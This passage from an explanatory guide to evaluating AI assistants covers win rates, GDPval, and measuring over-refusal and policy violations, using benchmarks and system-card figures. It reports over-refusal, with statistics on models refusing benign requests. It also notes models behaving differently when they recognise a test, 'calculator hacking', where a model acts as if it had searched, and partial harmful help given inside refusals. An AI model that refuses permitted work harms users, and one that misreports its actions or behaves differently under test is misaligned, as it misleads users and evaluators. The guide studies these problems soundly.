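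Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a probability from several influences:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

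The logistic function turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. *θ* is the model's general advantage over the baseline. With only that term, the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *φ* measures how much the judge rewards it. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. *γ* describes how hard instruction *x* is for the baseline, and *ψ* measures how much that affects the model's chances.

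After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the wordiness instructions. The ranking of 38 models also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and the Arena's voters may themselves favour long answers.

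Chatbot Arena's *style control* extends the idea by adding answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry regression. It then estimates how people would vote if both answers were equal on all of these.

These corrections treat length and formatting as irrelevant to quality, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the shop's new version states the arrival date whenever it has issued a refund, which makes those replies a sentence longer. If those replies also win more often, the regression can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the extra words, and it may attribute the wins to length. The corrected win rate would then understate a real improvement. Style control could also discount the benefit of a numbered list that helps a customer follow five steps to return a parcel.

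The estimate is also unreliable when one model's answers are nearly always longer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Without both, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate the result at equal lengths.

A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula treated the losses as an effect of short length, so it raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of *φ* reduced it to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected figure.

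A small team can skip the regression and report the ordinary win rate alongside the win rate for pairs whose replies are about the same length. If the new version wins only when its replies are longer, someone should read those replies and check whether the extra words give the customer any information.

### GDPval: experts in place of voters

OpenAI's GDPval uses experts to compare professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, people from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human expert. The best model in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work matched or beat the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so the model was further from parity than 47.6% would suggest.

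The graders' disagreement also affects the win rate. If one piece of work in each pair is truly better and two graders err independently, 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was truly better in 70% of pairs would then win only 63% of them. Real experts may disagree because they want different things, so this calculation illustrates the effect but is not a correction to apply to win rates.

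Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work more thoroughly, including its layouts, raised its win rate by five points. A single win rate combines appearance and accuracy in whatever proportion the graders use.

Models have improved greatly since then. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied against the experts in 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra. A fixed opponent becomes less useful for distinguishing between models as their scores approach 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

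Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, now compares models with each other on the 220 public tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three model judges decides each comparison without seeing the models' names, and ties count as half a win. The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600 points. In late November 2026, the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, and a nine-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons, so the top three are effectively tied. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corresponds to winning about 82%. The scale includes no human work, so it doesn't show whether any model matches a professional.

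*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) still uses the human expert's work for comparison but replaces the expert graders with a model judge. In a check of three such judges, any two gave the same verdict on 72.3% to 77.2% of pairs. Agreement between models doesn't show that experts would reach the same verdicts. OpenAI's own automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

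OpenAI has also compared GDPval gains with business use of its models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), use of the company's most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

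### Why a winning version may not be ready to ship

A win rate describes only the relative quality of two versions. If both misstate the returns policy, one of them still wins. The win rate also doesn't show how much better the winner is, because a friendlier greeting and a correct refund amount each count as one win. A version could win 60% of comparisons through slightly better wording and lose the other 40% through serious mistakes. The team needs pass rates to find out whether replies are good enough, and the graders' reasons to find out why a version won.

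The greatest danger is a rare, serious failure. Suppose the shop compares its current version, A, with a new version, B, on 300 refund questions. Graders, who see only the replies, like B's short, confident style and prefer B in 180 comparisons, with no ties. B's win rate is 60%, with a *p*-value below 0.001, so the preference is almost certainly real.

A colleague then checks the refund records. In six conversations the refund had failed, but B told the customer that the money was on its way. A admitted the failure and gave the address of the refunds desk.

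| | Questions | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies match the records | 294 | 174 | 120 |
| B confirms a refund that doesn't exist | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 180 | 120 |

B won all six of these comparisons because its reply sounded better than an admission of failure. If the graders had seen the records and preferred A in all six, B would still have won 174 of 300, and its win rate would have dropped by only two points, to 58%.

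If the 300 questions are typical and 5,000 customers ask about refunds each month, B would mislead about 100 of them. Under the shop's release rule, one false confirmation in a critical case blocks B. The team can still keep B's wording, which graders preferred, by adding the software check on refund confirmations and then running the critical cases and the comparison again.

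## How do you measure whether a feature refuses the right things?

Twenty of the shop's 60 cases test refusals, with ten requests the assistant should decline and ten similar ones it should answer. An assistant that declined all 20 would never give out another customer's address, but it would also turn away customers who asked which address the shop had for them.

A refusal rate counts both refusals that protect someone and refusals that only get in a customer's way, so it isn't a safety score. To separate the two, the team has to compare what the assistant did with what it should have done.

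| | Assistant declines | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| It should decline | Correct refusal | Missed refusal |
| It should answer | Over-refusal | Correct answer |

The *correct-refusal rate* is the share of prohibited requests that the assistant declines, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share of legitimate requests that it declines. *Youden's J*, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, is the difference between them:

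$$J = \text{correct-refusal rate} - \text{over-refusal rate}$$

A perfect assistant scores 1. An assistant scores 0 if it declines everything (1 − 1) or answers everything (0 − 0), and about 0 if it decides by coin toss. A negative score means the assistant declines legitimate requests more often than prohibited ones.

Suppose the team writes two new sets of instructions about what to decline, and runs both on the 20 cases.

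| Version | Prohibited requests declined | Legitimate requests declined | Refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 0.6 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% | 0.8 |

Measured by J, B distinguishes the two kinds of request somewhat better than A and much better than a coin toss. A manager who saw only the refusal rates might think that A was safer and that B was no better than a coin toss, which would also decline about half of the requests.

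But with only ten requests of each kind, B's lead could be luck. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates into an interval for J, gives 0.20 to 0.83 for A and 0.37 to 0.92 for B.

The team also has to decide what counts as a refusal. If the assistant says it can't find an order because the database is down, that failure belongs in the ordinary pass rate. The assistant isn't withholding the information because of its refusal instructions, so rewriting them won't fix the problem.

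### When is the stricter version better?

J gives the two rates equal weight, regardless of how serious each mistake is and how often customers make prohibited requests. Suppose that out of 10,000 customer requests, 100 are prohibited and 9,900 are legitimate, and that both versions refuse each kind at the same rate as in the tests.

| Version | Missed refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3,960 |
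| B | 10 | 990 |

Version A has ten fewer missed refusals but refuses 2,970 more legitimate requests, or 297 for each missed refusal it avoids. It is the better choice only if one missed refusal does more harm than 297 wrongful ones.

The same calculation works for any two versions. Let *π* be the share of requests that are prohibited, *m* the share of prohibited requests that a version answers, and *f* its over-refusal rate. The stricter version, A, costs less overall when

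$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed refusal}}{\text{cost of an over-refusal}} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{f_A-f_B}{m_B-m_A}$$

For the shop, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.3/0.1, or 297. It would be 3 if half of all requests were prohibited, as in the 20 test cases, and 2,997 if 1 in 1,000 were.

Choosing the version with the higher J assumes that a missed refusal is (1 − *π*)/*π* times as bad as an over-refusal. When 1 request in 100 should be refused, that is 99 times as bad. That ratio may be reasonable, but a team that relies on J has adopted it without discussing it.

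Suppose each over-refusal costs the shop $5 because a member of staff has to answer the customer instead. The threshold of 297 then corresponds to $1,485. If B's missed refusal was a wrongly granted $20 goodwill credit, the loss is far below that threshold and B is the better version. Giving out the address of a customer who is hiding from a former partner could do far more than $1,485 of harm. It is also on the shop's list of critical cases, so it would block B regardless of its J.

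The choice between A and B therefore depends on which request B answered, and J doesn't show that. The team could avoid the choice by letting the assistant open only the logged-in customer's account. The team could then use B's instructions without relying on them to protect addresses.

The figure of 297 is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed refusal. The Wilson interval for B's miss rate is about 2% to 40%, so even if the other three rates were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from about 70 to 1,700. If the team expects the cost ratio to fall in that range, it needs to test more prohibited cases before it can use the ratio to choose.

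### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Researchers began building test sets for over-refusal in 2023, when Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, automatically generated 80,000 such prompts in ten categories. About 1,000 of them form a harder subset that challenged even the best models of the time, and another 600 truly toxic prompts serve as a contrast. They tested 32 models. The set covers many more wordings than XSTest does, but nobody can read 80,000 prompts closely, so a team that uses them should check a sample of the labels.

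*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) extended XSTest to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. Many of the unsafe prompts differ from a safe one by only a few words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights", and its unsafe partner replaces the lights with a person. A model that decides whether to refuse based only on the word "strangle" will get one of the two wrong.

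The researchers tested four models and graded the replies by hand. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, fully or partly, and 81.3% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused about 27% of the safe prompts and 91% of the unsafe ones. (The paper also gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL on safe prompts, but this doesn't fit its breakdown by type of prompt.) DeepSeek-R1 has the higher J, 0.77 against 0.63, yet it answered about twice as many unsafe prompts as Qwen2-VL. As with the shop's two versions, choosing between the models also requires knowing how harmful it is to refuse a safe prompt and to answer an unsafe one.

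Over-refusal can be much more common in a conversation than in reply to a single message. Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 scenarios, such as a sociology class that debates controversial questions, each with 20 prompts that are safe in that setting. Qwen2-VL refused around 70% of these on average. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but it fully answered only a little over 60% on average. However, the models received the scenario description only with the first prompt. After that, they received the new prompt and up to four of their own recent replies. Many of the prompts would be unsafe outside the scenario, so some refusals may have been reasonable given the text the model received.

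This matters for the shop because its assistant might verify a customer early in a conversation and then lose that information. Single-message tests would never reveal this problem. A job with several steps also gives the assistant several chances to refuse. If it wrongly declines 10% of the time at each of three steps, 27% of customers will be refused before they finish.

### RefusalBench: the right answer depends on the labels

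*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests form 47 sets of three, and each set repeats the same task with three different proteins. The "benign" request involves a human protein, and the "borderline" one involves a protein from a germ that requires special precautions or is a public-health priority. The "dual-use" request involves a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls.

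Each model received each request five times, and three model judges classified most of the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. To calculate J, the researchers treated refusals of dual-use requests as correct and refusals of benign ones as over-refusals. They also wrote 15 separate prompts that explicitly ask for something harmful, which allow a second version of J. These are the results for six of the models:

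| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Explicitly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
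| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest J (0.787) on the dual-use requests but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but hardly distinguished between the groups, so its J was almost as low as that of Llama 3.3 70B, which refused almost nothing.

When a developer tightens its rules, a model can start refusing more benign requests, as happened between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. A request counts as refused here if the model declined it in most trials. By that measure, 4.7 refused 23 requests that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so that rate could not improve, and J fell by about two thirds.

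The biggest weakness of these figures is that a fixed rule grouped the requests by protein and source organism, ignoring the user's purpose. One dual-use request asks for a protein that attaches to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. If the person asking is a drug researcher, Claude's refusal was an over-refusal and Grok may have been right to help. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge whether refusals in the borderline group were justified. The same seems true of many dual-use requests, since they are also worded as legitimate research.

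The 15 explicitly harmful prompts have much clearer labels because they rule out any defensive or medical purpose. When they replace the dual-use requests in the ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from eighth place to second. A model that answers researchers' questions about dangerous organisms and refuses open requests for harm may be behaving as its developer intended. But explicit requests are easier to recognize, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model would notice a harmful request disguised as research.

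Fifteen prompts is also a small sample. For a model that refused in all 75 trials, the researchers give a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%. With one result per prompt instead of five, the interval would start at 80%.

The shop can make the same mistake with its labels. Suppose the policy's owner reviews the ten prohibited requests and decides that two are legitimate. In both, a customer asks to see a delivery address they typed in themselves when they sent a gift. Version B had answered one and declined the other.

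| Version | Prohibited requests declined | Legitimate requests declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 2 of 12 | 0.83 |

Version B now has no missed refusals. It does as well as A on prohibited requests and better on legitimate ones, so the threshold of 297 no longer matters. Neither version's replies have changed. The team should therefore ask the policy's owner to check the label on every missed refusal and over-refusal before debating how to weigh the two kinds of error.

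The right label for a request, answer or refuse, may depend on facts outside the message. If someone asks "Which address is on order 4127?", the feature should answer only if that person placed the order.

### What Claude Fable 5.1's refusal figures cover

Developers publish their own results in *system cards*, long reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which use the same model with different safeguards. It reports both whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers benign ones. Anthropic tested the model with single messages in seven languages and 16 policy areas, some harmful and some benign but on sensitive subjects.

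The *harmless response rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the reply did not help with the harm. Anthropic measured it through the API, the interface developers build on, without a *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Anthropic also measured it with the system prompt of its chat app, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
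|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the harmless-response rate gives approximately J, although a harmless response isn't always a refusal. Fable 5.1 scores lowest of the four models on this measure through the API (0.947) and highest on claude.ai (0.992). A team that chooses a model by its API scores could therefore pick the wrong one for a product with its own instructions.

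The cost formula also shows whether the system prompt is worthwhile. The prompt prevents harmful replies to 4.86% of harmful requests but adds refusals of 0.34% of benign ones. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the prompt is worthwhile when a harmful reply is more than about 7 times as bad as an over-refusal. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 70 times. Real benign messages are probably less sensitive than the ones in the test, so the true thresholds may be lower.

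Other models can be far more sensitive to instructions. In a smaller experiment, Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their requests. The refusal rates of three models from other developers varied by 27 to 87 percentage points between prompts, mostly because one prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. The shop should test refusals with the exact instructions it will use, and repeat the test whenever they change.

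A team should measure refusals in the finished product, because customers use the model and its filters together. Anthropic found an over-refusal rate of 0% in tests that left out the extra safeguards it applies in production. RefusalBench used the public API and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign requests. The models and prompts also differed, but 99.8% of Claude's refusals in RefusalBench carried the same reason code, which suggests that a separate filter caused most of them. Anthropic says that its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 will still block some benign uses.

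These figures are one version old. Anthropic announced the successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz reviewed their system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Grading help within limits

So far, each reply has been either a refusal or an answer, but some requests call for both. Suppose a customer writes, "My mother's parcel hasn't come. What address did you send it to?" The assistant must not reveal the address, but it can explain that the mother can check it in her own account, and offer to email her the tracking details. A reply that says only "I can't share that information" follows the rule but doesn't help the customer.

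In 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method for this kind of reply, called *safe completions*, with its GPT-5 models. Under the older approach, a model learned to answer in full the requests it judged acceptable and refuse the rest. With safe completions, the safety rules apply to the content of the reply, and the model learns to be as helpful as it can within them.

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) measures over-refusal and safe completion on health questions, where a safe completion is high-level guidance that is as helpful as possible without enabling harm. Its 31,920 benign prompts are close to the boundary between safe and harmful requests and cover seven categories, such as self-harm and medical misinformation. Among the 30 models tested, those tuned for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest benign prompts, while specialized medical models often sacrificed safety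 for usefulness. Larger models, including GPT-5, tended to refuse more than smaller ones, so a more capable model won't necessarily be better at deciding what to refuse.

RefusalBench also shows how much a yes-or-no measure of refusal can miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17% of the dual-use requests, but it answered just 16% in full and gave partial, hedged help with 64%. Nine of the 18 main models refused fewer than half of these requests and gave partial help with at least a tenth. The researchers did not assess how useful the partial help would be to someone with bad intentions. They note that it could range from a complete method with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject.

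Across all 19 models, 20% of replies to benign requests were refusals, and about another 18% were hedged or incomplete. If a customer asks how to return a kettle and gets half the steps and a warning, the reply isn't a refusal, but the customer may still need to call the shop.

Adding a third grade changes the measure considerably. Suppose the shop compares version B with a new version, C, on the original ten prohibited requests, and that both versions decline one of the ten legitimate requests.

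| Replies to the ten prohibited requests | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and offers nothing else | 9 | 2 |
| Helps within the limits | 0 | 7 |
| Gives what it should not | 1 | 1 |
| J if limited help counts as declining | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| J if limited help counts as answering | 0.8 | 0.1 |

C breaks the rule exactly as often as B and is much more useful to customers, but neither reading shows this. Under one, C is as good as B, and under the other it is hardly better than a coin toss.

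The shop should report breaches separately from the share of replies that offered useful help. If it combined the three grades into one score, helpful replies could offset breaches, as happens with HealthBench's points.

The middle grade also needs a definition, or graders will use it for everything that is hard to classify. Yuan and colleagues used "partial refusal" for replies that refuse at first and then answer, for irrelevant replies that misread the question, and for a model's statement that it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number. These replies need different fixes, and the last may not need fixing at all.

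Replies that open with a refusal are easy to misgrade. For its 15 explicitly harmful prompts, RefusalBench used a program that searched the first 600 characters of each reply for refusal phrases. This method would count a reply as a refusal even if it refused in the first sentence and gave the harmful details in the fifth. The program agreed with the model judges on 97.3% of 150 examples, but those examples came from the main set of requests, not from the 15 harmful prompts.

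Anthropic saw a milder form of this in Fable 5.1. In one test, the model declined to name a drug dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. If the grading had accepted advice on reducing harm, the gap would have been smaller for the same model.

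The shop can avoid most of these problems by writing two questions for each prohibited request, one about what the reply must not contain and one about the help it should offer. For the mother's parcel, a program can search the whole reply for her street and postcode, and a model judge can check for indirect disclosures, such as "the blue house opposite the station". The judge then decides whether the reply explains how she can find the address herself.

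## How do you define and count policy violations?

The *policy-violation rate* is the share of outputs, conversations or users affected by a breach of a written rule. The shop's assistant might breach a rule when a customer asks for someone else's address, but it can also do so when answering an ordinary question. For example, it might mention another customer's name while explaining a late parcel, or promise a refund that the policy rules out. Before calculating the rate, the shop has to decide exactly what counts as a breach and what total to divide by.

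### From a written rule to a test

Even a rule as specific as "No refund after 30 days" is ambiguous. The 30 days could start with the order or the delivery, and the customer might have to request the refund within that time or receive it by then. The policy's owner has to settle these points, and writing examples that fall just on either side of the line is a good way to find them.

| | No refund after 30 days | No other customer's data |
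|---|---|---|
| Definition | The customer must ask within 30 days of delivery. Faulty goods are exempt. | The reply must not reveal or confirm personal details from another account. |
| Just allowed | The customer asks on day 30 and the assistant pays on day 33. | The assistant repeats an address the customer typed, without saying whether it is right. |
| Just forbidden | The customer asks on day 31 and the assistant pays. | The assistant confirms that the address the customer guessed is right. |
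| Code can check | The delivery, request and refund dates | Whether the reply contains an address, email or phone number found only on another account |
| Needs judgement | Whether "that should be fine" on day 40 promises a refund | Whether "you're very close" confirms a guess |
| Severity | Medium, because the shop loses some money | Critical for a home address, lower for a first name |

As in the kettle case, a program can check the shop's records, but a person or model judge has to decide what the wording promises or reveals. Refusing a valid request on day 30 is the opposite error, over-refusal, which the team should count separately.

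Each breach gets its own severity grade, because the same rule covers leaking a first name and leaking a home address, which is more serious. The shop should report the number of breaches at each grade, because a leaked address could go unnoticed in a single total that also counts late refunds.

The definition also has to cover partial breaches. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a simulated user repeatedly asked Claude Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could construct such a list. In its newest tests of online influence campaigns, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful result as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing. The shop likewise needs to decide whether a reply that gives the street but leaves out the house number is a violation.

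### Replies, conversations, customers or views

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies in a month, across 2,500 conversations with 2,000 customers, and 50 replies break a rule. The violation rate depends on whether you count replies, conversations or customers, and on how the violations are spread among them.

| Unit | One breach each for 50 customers | Five breaches each for 10 customers |
|---|---|---|
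| Replies | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Conversations | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Customers | 2.5% | 0.5% |

(Each affected customer has all their breaches in one conversation.)

The rate per reply is the same in both situations, although the first affects five times as many customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures describe the users' state, not violations by the model, but violation rates per user and per message can differ in the same way.

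It makes sense to count leaked addresses by conversation, because one leak does the damage however good the other replies are. For mistakes that wear people down through repetition, it is better to count by customer. If many people see the same output, the team should count exposures. For example, 4,000 customers may read one wrong sentence about refunds in an AI-written help page.

The team should also count how often a rule could have been broken. If 100 of the 2,500 conversations include a late refund request, and the assistant wrongly agrees in ten, the violation rate is 0.4% of all conversations but 10% of those where the rule applied. The first figure would halve if half as many customers made late requests, even if the assistant hadn't improved.

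### Why 99% and 60% can describe the same model

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm show how much the choice of test and unit matters.

| Test | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests that got a harmless response | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The single-request and conversation tests use different prompts and different pass standards, so the 39-point gap doesn't measure how much worse the model does in conversation. The single requests are a fixed set in several languages. For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user, adapting to each reply. A single response passes if it doesn't facilitate harm, while a conversation must throughout satisfy a rubric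 written for that area of risk.

Length alone probably can't explain the gap. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation would need about 73 replies before its chance of having no failures fell to 60%. Unless the conversations were extremely long, most of the difference must come from harder messages, pressure that builds up over the conversation, or a stricter rubric. We can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed.

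Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or validated a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic considers these statements undesirable, though they consistently appeared in responses that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. So 60% doesn't mean that the model encouraged self-harm in the other 40% of conversations.

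Comparisons within a row are safer. The claude.ai system prompt raised the share of appropriate conversations by 34 points, far more than the margins of error. But Claude Opus 5's 69% (±9) without a system prompt isn't clearly better than Fable 5.1's 60%. A margin of 14 points is what you'd expect from about 50 independent conversations, so this test can detect only large differences.

In similar tests, OpenAI scores individual messages rather than whole conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that August's updates, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy in simulated conversations about self-harm. This figure can't be converted into one comparable with the 60% without the results for each conversation, because the share of conversations without violations depends on how the violations are distributed. If every conversation had ten replies, 35% of conversations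 would have no violations if violations were independent, 90% if they were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and only 1% if they were spread as thinly as possible.

### Hard tests and ordinary traffic

Both companies' tests are deliberately difficult. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from real conversations, focusing on cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy on gore in 23.5% of the August test cases. That figure is useful for comparing models on the same cases, but not for estimating how often ordinary replies about violence break the policy.

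Choosing cases because a model failed them also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose the shop collects 100 messages on which the old version broke a rule, and the old version breaks the rule on such messages half the time. If the team ran the old version again, it would break the rule on about 50 of them. A new version with 50 violations would therefore be no better, although it would seem to have fixed half of the failures. A fair comparison requires fresh trials of both versions.

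A change on a hard test may not show up in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the simulated self-harm conversations, a statistically significant drop from the previous model's 96.7%. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users. The test may exaggerate rare situations, or the trial may have been unable to detect a small increase in rare undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

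A more direct way to predict the violation rate in real traffic is to replay past conversations with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a model judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real traffic to check their forecasts.

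Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes in disallowed content where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's hard test cases correctly predicted seven, about what guessing would achieve. A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and the replayed conversations looked more natural than conventional tests. When the researchers asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

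For GPT-5.4, only 11 of the 20 category forecasts were closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, which mattered more than changes in what users asked.

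The shop could replay last month's messages to a new version of its assistant, using a copy of the order system with the records as they stood when each message arrived. The copy has to behave like the real system, including its errors and delays, but must not make real payments.

### Counting rare violations

After release, the shop could run an automatic detector on every reply. Suppose that 50 of the month's 10,000 replies (0.5%) break a rule. The detector catches 95% of violations and correctly clears 99% of the replies that comply. (These are its sensitivity and specificity, with a violation now as the "positive" result.)

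The detector flags about 47 of the 50 violations and about 100 (1%) of the 9,950 good replies. Only 32% of these roughly 147 flags are real violations, even though the detector classifies about 99% of replies correctly. If 5% of replies broke a rule, 83% of its flags would be real violations.

A dashboard that treated every flag as a violation would show a rate of 1.5%, three times the true one. It would also understate improvement. If the assistant's violations fell by half, flags would fall only from 147 to about 124, because nearly all the false alarms would remain. The team can correct for this if it has measured the detector's errors, but with violations this rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate would make the corrected rate unreliable.

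A *random audit* avoids the problem because people read replies chosen at random, whether or not the detector flagged them. If they find five violations in 1,000 replies, the estimate is 0.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. The shop would need to read about 9,400 independent replies before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%.

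Even a very large sample can miss rare violations. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one violation only if the true rate is at least about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%, which OpenAI has also calculated.

The detector is still better for finding individual violations. Staff would read about three flagged replies to find one violation, compared with about 200 replies chosen at random.

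### How YouTube samples views

Since 2017, YouTube has used random sampling to estimate its *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Google's *Transparency Report*, which excludes spam from the figure, describes the basic method. YouTube samples views, reviewers decide whether each video broke the rules, and the company combines their decisions into an estimate.

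The violative view rate counts views, so a violating video with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stays up for more than a day but gets only 100 views with one that reaches thousands of people in the few hours before its removal. A measure based on removal times would make the second look better. YouTube put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16% to 0.18%, meaning that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of violating videos. This was down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017.

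Google paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, judged it statistically sound, but did not have access to the underlying data or assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions. YouTube uses *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the views into groups (strata) and sampling each group separately. A classifier scores each video for risk, and YouTube takes a larger share of its sample from the riskier groups. Barnett illustrates this with an invented population and a day's sample of 4,000 views:

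| Group | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
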